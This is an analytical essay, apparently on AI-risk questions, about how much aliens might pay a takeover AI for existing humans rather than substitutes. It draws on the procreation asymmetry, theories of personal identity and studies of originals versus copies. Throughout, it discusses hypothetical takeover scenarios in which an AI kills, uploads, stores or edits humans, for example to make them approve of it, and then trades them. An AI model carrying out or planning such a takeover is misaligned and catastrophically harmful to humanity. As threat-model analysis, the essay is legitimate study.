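Most people believe it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but suffering, but few believe they have a duty to create a child merely because it would be happy. Jan Narveson first discussed this pair of beliefs in 1967, and philosophers call it the procreation asymmetry. It belongs to a family of person-affecting views, which hold that wellbeing matters because of the people who have it.

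If there is no moral reason to create happy people, creating a billion of them does nothing to make up for letting a billion others die, so *Vs* is zero or close to it. A buyer who wanted only to save the existing humans would pay up to their full value of 100, as in the bottom row of the earlier table. Saving them is clearly a reason to pay, because person-affecting views don't weaken our reasons to help people who already exist.

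Johann Frick developed the best-known recent defense of the asymmetry in a dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), and in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). Frick traces the opposing view to the assumption that we should produce as much value as possible. Few people think this way about other values. Justice matters, for example, but nobody should create more people so that they can treat one another justly.

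Roughly, the argument is that people's wellbeing matters only because people themselves matter. A person matters because of properties that give them moral status, such as having interests and being able to choose ends. Someone who never exists has no properties. So if a possible person never comes to exist, their missing happiness is not a moral concern, and it gave no one a reason to create them.

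Frick compares having children to making promises. If you promise to walk a neighbor's dog tomorrow, you have a reason to do it. You have no reason to make a promise just because you would keep it, but you do have a reason not to make one you would break. Likewise, anyone who creates a person acquires a reason to make that person's life worth living, and should not create people whose lives cannot be made worth living. For a buyer who accepts this, making substitutes brings new obligations and no moral gain. If the substitutes' lives might go badly, *Vs* could even be negative.

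*Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that Frick conflates the idea that we should help people for their own sakes with the idea that we have reasons to do so only if they exist. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, as Chappell's improved utilitarian does, and would still value substitutes. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) also criticize Frick's account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, though they consider it more plausible than earlier ones. Frick quotes John Broome, who argued against the underlying intuition for almost fifteen years and still finds it attractive. Broome also observes that when people judge the value of safer roads, they count the lives saved but ignore the survivors' future descendants.

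Even a buyer convinced of the asymmetry might not offer much, because it would value other existing people even though it saw no value in substitutes. If it could produce 4 units of benefit for each unit of resources spent on its own citizens, it would pay at most 25 units for humans worth 100. An alien civilization with many sick or poor members might reasonably help them first. A very rich one, whose members already had everything they needed, would be willing to pay much more.

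Frick also mentions a weaker version of the asymmetry, on which we have some reason to create happy people, but much less than we have to benefit people who exist. If *Vs* were 10 instead of zero, both kinds of buyer in the earlier table would still pay several times what they would pay with a premium of 10.

Frick argues that someone can consistently want humanity to survive while seeing no reason to create happy people. People spend millions each year on preserving rare species, including some of no known scientific or aesthetic interest, because they think the species are valuable in their own right. They do not conclude that these species should have as many members as possible. Humanity could be valuable in the same way, for its languages, its art and its sense of history.

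An alien could easily share this concern, but that might not help most of the eight billion people alive now. A small group of existing humans could keep the species going, and new humans made from a genetic record would also do so in the biological sense. But Frick adds that much of what we value about humanity would be lost if each generation vanished before the next hatched from eggs, because there would be no traditions and no ties between parents and children. Substitutes with no connection to earlier humans would lack these too. A buyer who wanted human culture to continue would therefore pay a premium for enough existing humans to pass it on, perhaps a few thousand, and little or nothing extra for the rest.

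### Love and shared history

In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives Job twice as many animals as before and ten more children. Nebel remarks that Job still had reason to regret the replacement of his first children. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* similarly contrasts losing a book with losing a child. A new copy of the book makes up for the loss, except perhaps for some notes in the margins. If Ada's parents adopted Eva after Ada died, they might love Eva just as much, but this would not make up for any part of losing Ada.

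For someone who loves one of the existing humans, then, a substitute might be welcome for its own sake but would not reduce the loss. The premium could be nearly as large as the value of the person's life. Love is also clearly a reason to pay, as when people pay ransoms. Matolcsi's wish to save friends and their children is a reason of this kind, and it does not depend on any theory about the value of existing things.

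How far such a premium extends depends on what gives someone a reason to love. *On "Love as Valuing a Relationship"* (2007), a blog essay, discusses Niko Kolodny's thesis that your reason for loving a person is your relationship with her. This explains why a better or identical stranger cannot replace a friend, since the stranger has no history with you. On this view, aliens have no reason to love anyone on Earth. Humans who survived in another branch would have such a reason if the branches separated shortly before the takeover and the people in the failed branch count as their own friends. If the branches separated centuries earlier, the survivors would know no one in the failed branch.

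Some kinds of love do not need a shared past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes agape, the unconditional love traditionally attributed to God, as independent of who the particular person is. A benevolent alien could have this attitude toward all eight billion existing humans. But it could have the same attitude toward eight billion substitutes once they existed, so agape alone gives no reason to prefer the originals. Bagley's *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy* argues that there are several kinds of personal love, all of which involve valuing someone as a particular individual. If so, Kolodny may have described only one of them, and aliens who spent long enough among humans might come to love some of them in another way. Because the aliens would have to meet humans first, the seller has a reason to sell a few people at a low price.

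A buyer with no attachments of its own could also have reason to pay for existing humans because the people it had already bought were attached to them. Nebel points out that we can have reason to preserve what other people value, even if we do not value it ourselves, because its loss would harm them. If an alien bought one human and wanted that person to be happy, the seller would still have the person's parents, children and friends. The alien could make substitutes for these people, but the person it bought would not accept them. It would then have to pay for the originals as well, and for their friends in turn.

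## Which copy or continuation counts as the same person

An alien that wants to buy someone's mother has to decide what would count as delivering her. The seller might offer a living woman, a scan of her brain, or a program with her memories and a more agreeable personality. Philosophers have long discussed similar cases, and their theories disagree about most of what a seller could offer. This disagreement affects the price, because a buyer who thinks the delivered person is someone else will consider her a substitute and won't pay the identity premium.

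### Three accounts of identity

John Locke thought that a person lasts as long as their consciousness continues. Bernard Williams rejected this in a paper he wrote in 1955. He argued that a person must at least keep the same body to remain the same person, as the interviewer recalls in Cogito's *Interview with Bernard Williams* (2015).

In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) tested the idea with two stories. In one, a machine gives each of two people the other's memories and character. Afterwards, one of them will receive money and the other will be tortured. Someone choosing selfishly beforehand would want the money to go to the body that will have their memories, which suggests that the two people swap bodies. According to the course notes *Williams on expectations and the self*, this fits psychological theories of identity well and seems to refute bodily ones.

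The torture story describes the same events as the swap story, told to only one of the two people involved, but it suggests the opposite conclusion. A man who has you in his power says he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that before the torture he will remove some of your memories, then change your character, and finally replace both with those of another real person. According to the course notes *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023), Williams thinks you would still expect to feel the pain, because none of these changes would kill you.

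*Williams on the self and the future* (Ninan 2021) examines Williams's claim that imagining such a case from the inside supports bodily continuity, while imagining it from the outside supports psychological continuity. A buyer would see the case from the outside, so if aliens have intuitions similar to ours, they may be more willing to accept a scan as the same person than that person was before being scanned.

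Derek Parfit's account starts from psychological connections, such as remembering yesterday's conversation or carrying out last week's plan. Overlapping chains of these connections make up continuity, so you can be continuous with a five-year-old whose days you have almost entirely forgotten. Parfit (1973) argues that continuity is logically all-or-nothing but connectedness has degrees, and concludes that personal identity has degrees too.

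Parfit had made a more radical claim in 1971. *Identity and Continuity of Experience*, a Gifford lecture, describes it as the claim that identity lacks the importance we normally give it when we think about survival. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a new body, and both people wake up with your memories and character. They are two people, so they cannot both be you, and neither has a better claim to be you. But it would be strange to think this is as bad as death, since each has everything you would have wanted from a single successful transplant. Parfit concluded that we should care instead about psychological connection and continuity, which can survive when identity does not.

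Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory keeps identity but makes it depend on which other candidates exist. A later person is you if they developed causally from you, resemble you closely enough, and continue you more closely than anybody else does. Nozick allowed for disagreement about how much the body should count compared with the mind. A buyer who gives the body nearly all the weight will agree with Williams about most deliveries, so the more interesting case is a buyer who thinks a mind without its original body can be close enough.

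### Living bodies

On all three accounts, a living human with an intact mind is the same person. Under the model of expanding aliens mentioned earlier, though, an AI from Earth might wait hundreds of millions of years for its first customer. If it simply left people on Earth to live and have children, those alive at the takeover would die, and the customer would find only their distant descendants, who are different people on all three accounts. To sell the originals, the AI would need to stop them aging, freeze them or scan them.

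Someone who stopped aging and lived for a million years might remember nothing of their first century and share none of the aims they had then. Their continuity would be unbroken, but they would have no direct connections left to the person who lived through the takeover. A buyer who cared about connectedness would therefore have reason to prefer someone stored since the takeover to someone who had lived continuously since then. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects some buyers to want a pristine copy rather than one that has developed for millions of years in poor conditions. Both a collector and a friend of the original person could have this preference.

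### Uploads and stored scans

Suppose instead that the seller scans everyone, destroys their bodies and immediately runs the scans as uploads. If bodily continuity is necessary for survival, everyone has died and the uploads are new people who mistakenly believe that they remember Earth. Parfit thought that any cause of psychological continuity was good enough, including a machine that records a brain and builds another, so on his view the uploads preserve what matters in survival. On Nozick's view, an upload is the same person if it continues the original closely enough, because no other candidate is alive.

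This last answer changes if the scan leaves the body unharmed. The living human is then the closer continuer, and the upload is only a copy. A seller could make the upload count as the original person by killing the human, without changing the upload. Critics of Nozick's theory object that whether an earlier person and a later one are the same should depend only on those two. The objection is strong in a sale, since it would be perverse for a buyer to pay more for an upload because the seller had killed someone.

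The seller could also store the scans and let a customer run them billions of years later, but the delay makes little difference under these theories. People survive dreamless sleep and general anesthesia, and neither Parfit nor Nozick requires a person's experiences to continue without a gap. If bodily continuity is necessary for survival, the person died when the seller destroyed the body, so it hardly matters when someone runs the scan.

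However, the delay matters if the seller stores the brain itself. A frozen brain that a customer could later repair and revive would preserve physical continuity, or at least much more of it than a scan would. Eight billion brains at 1.4 kilograms each would weigh about 11 million tons, roughly one ten-thousandth of Turchin's estimate for a space habitat holding all of humanity. Freezing brains would be harder than keeping a few milligrams of data, but it would let the seller serve customers who regard a scan as only a record of someone who has died.

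Greenblatt counts people as dead if nobody ever runs their uploads, but running some uploads takes so few resources on a cosmic scale that he expects it to happen if anyone has any motive to do it. On this view, whether a person died in the year of the takeover can depend on what a customer decides a billion years later. This is odd, but we already talk this way about people whose hearts stop, since we say they died only if nobody revives them.

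### Several copies

A scan can be copied, so the seller could sell the same person to several buyers. Williams used this possibility against Locke in the 1955 paper that opens his collection *Problems of the Self* (Williams 1973). A man called Charles wakes up with what appear to be the memories and character of Guy Fawkes, who plotted to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. If this could happen to Charles, it could also happen to his brother Robert. The brothers cannot both be Fawkes, and nothing favors one over the other. Williams concluded that neither is Fawkes, and that Charles would not be Fawkes even without Robert. He argued that having someone's memories makes a person similar to that person, but not identical.

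Nozick can accept part of this. On his view, if only one copy wakes up, that copy is the original person, but if two equally good copies wake up at the same time, neither is the closest continuer and the original person no longer exists. If one copy wakes up a thousand years before the other, the earlier one has the longer history but the later one is more like the person who was scanned, so it is unclear which is closer. A buyer who followed Nozick would care a lot about what the seller did with the other copies, however far away they were. It might insist on exclusive rights or pay the seller to erase the scan.

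A buyer who followed Parfit would think that two copies each have the relation to the original that matters in survival, as the two people do after the divided-brain operation. This buyer would accept any copy, and concern for the original's survival would give them no reason to demand that it be the only one. Parfit's view seems the more sensible guide for someone who wants to see a friend again. If the woman who wakes up remembers your wedding and laughs at the same jokes, it would be odd to treat her as a stranger because another copy has woken up a billion light-years away.

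### Edited minds

A seller might edit people before selling them, perhaps to make them easier to look after or more grateful to the AI that killed everyone else. A buyer might do the same after the sale. If bodily continuity were all that mattered, a living human whose brain the seller had edited would still be the same person, however extensive the changes. A buyer would then pay the full premium for eight billion living people whose minds the seller had replaced with invented ones. Hardly anyone who cared about particular people would be satisfied with this. Williams's early claim was only that bodily continuity is necessary, so a buyer could accept it and also require an intact mind.

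On Parfit's account, a seller can deliver part of what the buyer values in the existing humans. Take the earlier buyer who wants one human population, values the existing humans at 100 and substitutes at 90, and will pay up to 15. If editing removes a fifth of people's psychological connections and the premium of 10 over substitutes shrinks in proportion, the edited humans are worth 98 to this buyer, and it will pay at most 13. The original person doesn't disappear at any single point, so the buyer and seller could negotiate over each memory. On Nozick's theory, by contrast, the nearest candidate must stop being close enough after some amount of editing, and the whole premium disappears at that point.

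Greenblatt's definition of death is much closer to Parfit's account than to a purely bodily one. He counts someone as dead if the AI changes them without informed consent in a way that effectively makes them an extremely different person. His examples are giving people wildly different preferences and rewiring everybody's brain to be highly approving of the AI. People changed in these ways could still be biologically alive. He also includes changes that the person would consider about as bad as death, even if they left the person recognizable.

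### Minds that happen to match

The last thing a buyer could receive is a mind that somebody builds without access to the person or any scan, but that turns out to match. It would have the right apparent memories, but the original person's experiences would not have caused them. All three accounts deny that this is the same person. The body is not continuous with the original, Parfit accepts any cause of psychological continuity but requires that there be one, and Nozick requires a continuer to have developed out of the original. Greenblatt draws the same line when he defines extinction, setting aside any humans an AI might later create or simulate who have no causal link to the people now living.

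Even so, Parfit thought that if an unreliable scanner happens to work perfectly, the result is as good as if the scanner had been reliable, because the effect is what matters. Someone who finds this convincing might wonder why a perfect match with no causal link to the original person should be any worse. The person who wakes up would feel the same and be just as glad to see the same friends. A buyer who accepts this cares only about the pattern of a mind, so they do not strictly need the seller.

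The answers can be set side by side. For Nozick, they assume that a mind can be close enough without its original body.

| Delivery | Bodily continuity required | Parfit | Nozick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living body, mind intact | Same person | What matters survives | Same person |
| Upload started at once, body destroyed | Someone else | What matters survives | Same person |
| Scan run billions of years later | Someone else | What matters survives | Same person, if no other copy is as close |
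| Several copies run together | All are someone else | What matters survives in each | None is the same person |
| Living body, mind heavily edited | Same person, unless the mind must also be intact | Little of what matters survives | Same person only if close enough |
| Chance match | Someone else | What matters does not survive | Someone else |

### What the people for sale would accept

Writers on AI takeover rarely choose between these theories. Greenblatt mostly leaves the question of uploading to the people being uploaded. He counts uploading people without their consent as death only if they would not accept it on reflection. This includes cases where they would object only because they strongly disliked what happened to them afterward.

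This rule is practical for estimating how many people an AI would harm, but it combines the question of whether someone survived with the question of whether they like the outcome. Someone might think that they had survived as an upload and still hate life in an alien zoo. Another person might think that uploading had killed them and be glad that a happy successor existed. A buyer trying to identify the originals would need to separate the two questions, because a person can be miserable and still be the original.

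The rule also depends on what "on reflection" means. A commenter under the same essay argues that most people would accept uploading once they understood it, especially if the AI offered them either a bare shelter or a far higher standard of living as an upload. But the commenter also says that most people, with their current beliefs, would consider uploading closer to death than to survival, and calls their consent ambiguous at best. Another commenter thinks many religious people would rather die and hope their souls go on than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens. Greenblatt finds the matter messy, but says that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would barely change his numbers, because keeping people physically alive costs only slightly more.

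Whether an upload is the same person as the original would matter to a buyer who wanted to respect people's wishes. The buyer would need evidence of what each person thought about uploading beforehand, and views would differ across eight billion people. Asking the uploads afterwards would not be enough. If uploading is death, the answers would come from other people, who have every reason to be pleased that it happened. The seller might also have edited the uploads to approve.

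Soares, replying to Greenblatt, argued that the ordinary concept of death becomes unreliable once aliens can buy several copies of a person, wake them after a long delay, or distort their mind before restoring it. He called the topic a tangent and did not try to settle these cases. He thought they were exotic enough, and close enough to death, that a warning about AI does not need to mention them.

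Soares groups together distortion, delay and multiple copies. This is reasonable if the aim is to warn people, since few would be reassured to learn that a distorted copy of them might live in a zoo. But it does not help much with a sale, because the three cases affect the premium very differently. Distortion reduces it on any account on which the mind matters, while delay alone need not reduce it at all. Multiple copies matter a great deal to a follower of Nozick and very little to a follower of Parfit.

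### Physical continuity as a reason to pay

In his 2022 essay, Soares suggested that anyone relying on the charity of distant aliens could just as well hope for aliens who would recover people's minds by simulating humanity. The aliens would not need to pay the AI anything. A commenter replied that this makes sense only if neither we nor the aliens value physical continuity as part of a person's survival. If physical continuity does matter, the aliens would have a reason to pay the AI to keep people physically alive, since recovering their minds elsewhere would not save them.

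The reply is good, and it applies more widely than the commenter claimed. If the simulation has no causal link to the people it copies, Parfit's and Nozick's accounts rule it out too. Soares's shortcut works only for aliens who care about a mind's pattern and not where it came from. Aliens who require some causal link would still have to deal with the seller, although they might accept scans. Only those who require physical continuity would have a reason to pay for bodies.

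The words "or the aliens" also matter, since aliens might think bodily continuity was a superstition and still pay for living bodies because the humans believed in it. Greenblatt appeals to such buyers when he asks about those who would not want an AI to do anything to people that those people consider as bad as death. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi similarly offers more planets for people left alive than for uploads.

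A commenter under Greenblatt's essay doubts that aliens would defer to us so readily. They might respect our agency about as much as we respect that of trees, and be kind to us without asking what we think kindness requires. This worry seems serious for very advanced buyers, because the more they differ from us, the less reason they have to use our theory of identity instead of their own.

Timing also matters, because aliens who arrive after the AI has destroyed everyone's bodies cannot pay for bodily survival. They could save people only if the AI predicted their wish while people were still alive. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that AIs would be able to trade acausally before their industry killed everyone, but the AI would also have to predict that some of its customers cared about bodies. The commenter who thought an AI would store scans expected it to lose only a few aliens with a weirdly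 specific preference for the original solar system. But preferring the original bodies is not so strange. Williams defended bodily continuity and many living people would probably agree with him, so an AI that knew human opinion well might at least keep the brains.

The commenter who raised physical continuity under Soares's essay added that aliens with frightening values might also want to influence what happens to our bodies and minds. A buyer who wanted to punish particular people would need the originals as much as their friends would, and would be willing to pay more for them if it held a strict standard of identity.

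### Strict and loose buyers

In general, a looser standard of identity weakens the seller, because more things count as the original and the buyer can get some of them elsewhere. The buyer in the earlier example will pay up to 15 for the existing humans. If it accepts any mind that matches, and can build matching minds for 7, it will pay the seller no more than 7. It still cares who people are and values the originals at 100, but it believes that the matching minds it can build count as originals.

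The effect is different if the seller has kept only scans. Ignoring the cost of running them, a buyer who insists on bodily continuity sees the people in the scans as substitutes worth 90, and will pay at most 5, the cost of making its own. A buyer who follows Parfit sees them as the people it wanted and will pay up to 15 if nobody else offers the same scans. The best customer for a seller of scans is therefore a buyer with an intermediate view, who accepts a recording of a person but insists that it comes from that person.

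Many buyers might be unsure which theory is right. A buyer who thinks there is a 50% chance that bodily continuity is necessary would value the people in the scans at 95, halfway between originals and substitutes, and pay up to 10 for them. It would still pay up to 15 for the same people alive. A seller who expected such a buyer could earn up to 5 more by keeping people's bodies, and would have reason to do so if the extra cost over keeping scans was less than 5.

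## How people choose between originals and copies

No buyer has ever chosen between eight billion existing people and a set of substitutes. The closest evidence comes from humans choosing between originals and copies of objects such as blankets, paintings and sweaters, and from surveys about whether it is good to create happy people. This evidence applies most directly to human civilizations that might have survived in other branches, since aliens might not share any of these tastes.

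### Children and the copying machine

In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested whether young children would accept an identical replacement for something they loved. The children, aged three to six according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, saw a conjurer's cabinet that looked like a scientific machine and seemed able to copy any object. They were less willing to accept a duplicate of an attachment object, such as a blanket they slept with every night, than of a favorite toy.

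A child who just disliked swapping things should have refused both duplicates equally often, so the more frequent refusals for the blanket suggest an attachment to that particular blanket. But a child who suspected that the machine made slightly worse copies would also have been less willing to risk the blanket than the toy.

In a second study, many of the children thought that something the Queen, Elizabeth II, had owned was worth more than its exact duplicate. They made no such distinction for a valuable object of another kind. This result is more relevant to a distant buyer, because the children had a history with their own blankets but not with the Queen's things. In Cohen's terms, the blanket had personal value for the child, while the Queen's possession could be valuable as a particular thing even to a stranger.

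Hood also tested whether children think a mind can be copied. As Scientific American reported, children saw what seemed to be a duplicate of a live hamster. Most believed the new hamster shared physical traits with the original, such as a broken tooth, but about half thought it would not share the original's memories. When the first hamster had a name, Dax, about 70% doubted that its mental traits had been copied. Hood suspects the name led children to see it as more human and unique.

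A seller of brain scans could overcome one of the two kinds of reluctance with a demonstration. Someone who doubts that a copy has the original's memories might change their mind if the copy described last summer's vacation correctly. But a child who agrees that the second blanket is identical and still wants the first has made no factual mistake that a seller could correct.

### Paintings and the people who made them

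In 1937, *The Disciples at Emmaus* sold for £1.8 million as a work by Vermeer. It lost most of its value when people learned that the forger Han van Meegeren had painted it, although the picture looked the same. George Newman and Bloom investigated why in five experiments with hypothetical cases (*Art and authenticity*, 2012). They concluded that people value an original partly because it is a unique creative performance and partly because the artist touched it.

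Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes an experiment in which 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half of them learned that two artists had painted the scene independently, and they tended to value the paintings similarly. The others learned that the second artist had copied the first, and they gave the copy an especially low value and the first painting an especially high one.

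This is nearly the reverse of how Parfit's and Nozick's theories treat people. In those theories, being copied from a person helps an upload count as that person, whereas these participants considered a copied painting a mere imitation. A buyer who judged people as the participants judged art might therefore prefer newly created humans, who would each be an original, to uploads of the dead. The comparison has a weakness, since a painting gets its credit from the artist's achievement and nobody earns credit for a person in quite that way.

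In the other experiment, 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the bronze much more highly if the sculptor had worked on it by hand than if machines had done most of the work. The difference was much smaller for furniture. For the bronze, the difference was larger when the sculptor had made only one. A seller that plans to sell the same brain scan many times might therefore get less for each copy, though a buyer who wanted a friend back might not care how many other copies there were.

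Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith later studied whether people see a duplicate as a continuer of the original, a concept Nozick applied to people. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* reports that participants were less likely to see duplicate artworks as continuers than duplicate tools. They were more willing to accept a duplicate artwork if the original artist had made it. A hammer matters for what it does, so another hammer that does the same job can replace it. A total utilitarian values people in a somewhat similar way, but the difference between artworks and tools suggests that many humans would not take this attitude toward everything they value.

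### Celebrities' belongings

People also pay for things because of who owned them. A shirt that Babe Ruth wore in the 1932 World Series sold for $24.1 million in 2024, according to *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?* (Chambers, 2025). A tennis racket that Serena Williams broke during the 2018 US Open final sold for $20,910, although nobody could play with it.

Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011), in *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, compared three explanations for why people value objects that celebrities have owned. The object might remind buyers of someone they like, buyers might expect to resell it at a profit, or they might believe in contagion, the idea that some trace of the owner has passed into the object through touch. The researchers concluded that market demand plays a part but that contagion is the critical factor.

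*Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, by Chan, Jin and colleagues, gives the sample sizes and effect sizes calculated from the published statistics. In the first experiment, the researchers kept data from 217 of the 245 participants. Each participant named someone, either famous or not, whom they considered very moral, very immoral or a mixture. The person's moral character accounted for about 22% of the variation in how much participants valued that person's possessions, while fame accounted for about 5%. Moral character also strongly affected whether participants wanted physical contact with the person, such as a hug or a handshake. Fame mainly affected how much participants thought other people would want the possessions.

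The second experiment, with 455 people, varied the contact and the demand directly. When participants admired the celebrity, emphasizing physical contact made them more willing to buy and accounted for about 13% of the variation, compared with 6% for market demand. When they despised the celebrity, emphasizing contact tended to make them less willing to buy, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation and may have had no effect, while demand accounted for 16%. The results therefore support the researchers' conclusion better for admired owners than for despised ones.

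Resale could also matter in a market for humans. An alien with no interest in people might buy some because it expected to sell them to another alien who wanted them. But resale cannot explain where the demand originates, as Chan and colleagues point out about celebrity memorabilia. A trader will pay only if it expects some later buyer to want humans for a reason other than resale.

These experiments were fairly small. Chan and colleagues calculate that a study would need 344 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the weakest of five key effects. Both the first experiment and the half of the second that varied contact had fewer. Chan and colleagues knew of no published direct replication, so they planned one with 1,200 people. In May 2025 Chambers approved the plan for Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews studies before researchers collect the data. One reviewer had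 advised against the project because few later papers had pursued the idea.

Real auctions provide separate evidence, since bidders spend their own money. Newman and Bloom compared sale prices with the auction houses' estimates. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity* reports that items generally sold for more when people thought the celebrity had touched them more. The belongings of the fraudster Bernie Madoff sold for slightly less when people thought he had touched them more. Contact made no difference for items that sold for over $10,000.

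This last result might count against buyers paying for existing humans, because buying eight billion people would be a very large purchase, but how much it does probably depends on the buyer. Most of the expensive items were jewelry, which is worth a great deal whoever wore it, while Babe Ruth's shirt would be worth very little if he had never worn it. People are probably more like the shirt for a buyer who cares about history, and more like the jewelry for a buyer who would be happy with any flourishing lives.

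### Americans, Indians and a moon rock

Most of this research used American participants, so it is hard to tell whether the premium is universal or local. Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, tested 241 adults in the United States and India. Each read about a machine that makes perfect copies, then judged the original and the copy of one object: a painting by a famous artist, a sweater that had belonged to John F. Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock.

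The scores are out of 100 and combine an estimate of the object's price with ratings of how much the participant would like to own it and whether it belongs in a museum.

| Object | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

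Americans valued Kennedy's sweater about 50 points above its copy. The gap among Indians was 11 points, which could have been due to chance. The difference between the countries was also large for the painting, but not statistically significant for the bone or the moon rock.

Indian participants might have known or cared less about Kennedy, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 609 people and a sweater belonging to each participant's favorite living celebrity. They also gave every original the same market price of $10,000. This time Indians valued the original more than the copy, but the gap was still smaller than among Americans.

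Gjersoe and colleagues think this is because American culture places more weight on unique individuals. They reject the idea that Indians believe less in contagion, because earlier studies found that Indians worry more about contamination than Americans do. Their explanation seems reasonable, but two countries can differ in many ways besides individualism, and all the participants were people who did paid tasks online.

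If the sweater scores were the values in the earlier example, with substitutes costing 5 to make, a buyer who wanted one population would pay up to about 55 with the American scores and 16 with the Indian ones. The scores don't measure resources, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show how much the seller's income could depend on a cultural difference within one species, and differences between species could be far larger.

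The moon rock may be a better guide to aliens than the sweater. People in both countries valued it because it came from far away, and it had no connection to any individual. Aliens could value humans in the same way, as specimens from a distant planet that no longer supports life. The seller could then charge more for existing humans than for copies, even if the buyer didn't love any of them. But like an alien who valued humans for their history, such a buyer might want only a few hundred.

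The scores also may not reflect participants' own preferences. The researchers told participants the original's market price and asked what the copy was worth. Someone who did not care which sweater they owned could still answer that the copy would sell for less, because other people care. Participants also rated how much they wanted to own each object, which partly addresses this problem, and these ratings correlated strongly with the price estimates. But the second experiment measured only price.

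### Cheap copies and cloned pets

Diamonds, unlike Kennedy's sweater, have very good duplicates. Laboratory-grown diamonds are chemically the same as mined ones, and people cannot tell them apart by eye. When they first became common in jewelry, they cost only somewhat less than mined stones, but production became much cheaper and they now sell for a small fraction of the price. Many couples buying engagement rings have switched to them, and the price of mined diamonds has fallen too.

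Some diamond buyers would have switched from mined to laboratory-grown stones even if they cared as much as before about where diamonds came from. Suppose a shopper will pay 20 more for a mined stone than for a laboratory-grown one. If the mined stone costs 100 and the laboratory-grown one costs 90, she buys the mined one. If the prices fall to 60 and 15, she switches, because the mined stone now costs 45 more. The most she would pay for a mined stone has fallen from 110 to 35, even though she would still pay the same 20 extra for it.

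Likewise, the price gap may have widened only because shoppers who would pay a small premium for mined stones stopped buying them, leaving those who would pay a large one. It does not show that people have become more attached to mined stones. A seller of humans could see the same pattern as substitutes became cheaper. Unless it cut its price, it would lose the buyers who only slightly preferred the originals and come to depend on the few who strongly preferred them.

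Tastes may also have changed. People value a mined diamond partly for what others think of it, and a laboratory-grown stone is less embarrassing when half of one's friends wear them. But laboratory-grown stones may also appeal less to shoppers who want to show that they spent a lot, now that everyone knows the stones are cheap. Neither effect would influence an alien that was buying humans and had nobody to impress.

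Pet cloning is a closer analogy to the sale of a person. An owner can pay more than $20,000 for a cat or dog with the same genes as one that has died, and grieving owners make up most of the consumer market. The clone has none of the first animal's memories. It is more like a twin born years later, and would be a new individual on all three accounts of identity discussed earlier.

These owners are therefore paying a large sum for a clone that is a substitute under those theories, when they could get an unrelated puppy for far less. This suggests that a substitute can be worth much more if it resembles the pet that died, since an owner who wanted only some dog to love would not pay extra for the genes. Some owners may also believe that the clone is their old pet, in which case they are mistaken about what they have bought.

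Owners who clone a pet could not buy more life for the original, so their choice does not show how much they would have paid for it. An owner who spends $20,000 on a clone might have spent twice as much to keep the first dog alive for another ten years. Owners who speak to journalists usually say that cloning was a good choice, but those who regret spending that much may be less willing to talk.

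Someone who has lost their family might pay well for genetic copies if they thought their family was gone for good. But if a seller of humans offered the original people, the copies would compete with them, and the buyer might be able to make copies from genetic records they already had.

### Whether new happy people count

A blanket or a diamond has no wellbeing, so the experiments on objects cannot show how much people value creating a happy person. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues tested this more directly by asking 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. Participants judged how much better or worse one more person would make it. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equally good, the average answer was 5.06 for an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one.

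The procreation asymmetry implies a neutral rating of 4 for adding a happy person. Participants instead thought adding a happy person was about as good as adding an unhappy one was bad. They even gave a slightly positive rating, 4.23, to adding a person whose life was neutral.

In a second study with 369 people, adding a happy person scored 5.64 in an empty world and 4.74 in one that already held ten billion people. Caviola and colleagues also describe a 2019 survey by the economist Dean Spears, who asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought the child's future happiness and suffering were both relevant, and only 15% thought suffering alone was.

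These results suggest that a seller should not count on its customers sharing Frick's view. If most people think it is good to create a happy person, substitutes are worth something to them, and a buyer like them would not pay the existing humans' full value. But the studies do not measure how much substitutes are worth, because participants judged one extra life when nobody else's was at stake. Someone could answer 5 to that question and still think that a thousand happy births would not make up for letting one person die.

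The identity premium depends on this comparison between saving people and creating them. David Reinstein discusses two evaluations of the study for The Unjournal, which commissions reviews of research. He looked for follow-up work on the question and found none. Researchers could easily ask people how many new happy lives would make up for one death, whether they would accept the replacement of humanity by equally happy people, and what they would give up to prevent it.

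Another study by Caviola and colleagues suggests that humans are unlike a buyer who always wants more, who would consider ten billion happy people ten times as good as one billion. The researchers asked 789 people to choose between civilizations of different sizes, in which everyone was either happy or unhappy, and told them to assume no overpopulation or shortage of resources. Those who considered happy civilizations preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. The median answer for the ideal size was 1.5 million.

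In this respect, most people seem closer to the buyer who wants one population and therefore has the higher price ceiling. However, the participants were comparing civilizations that did not exist yet. Thinking that 1.5 million happy people would be ideal does not imply being willing to let the other eight billion die.

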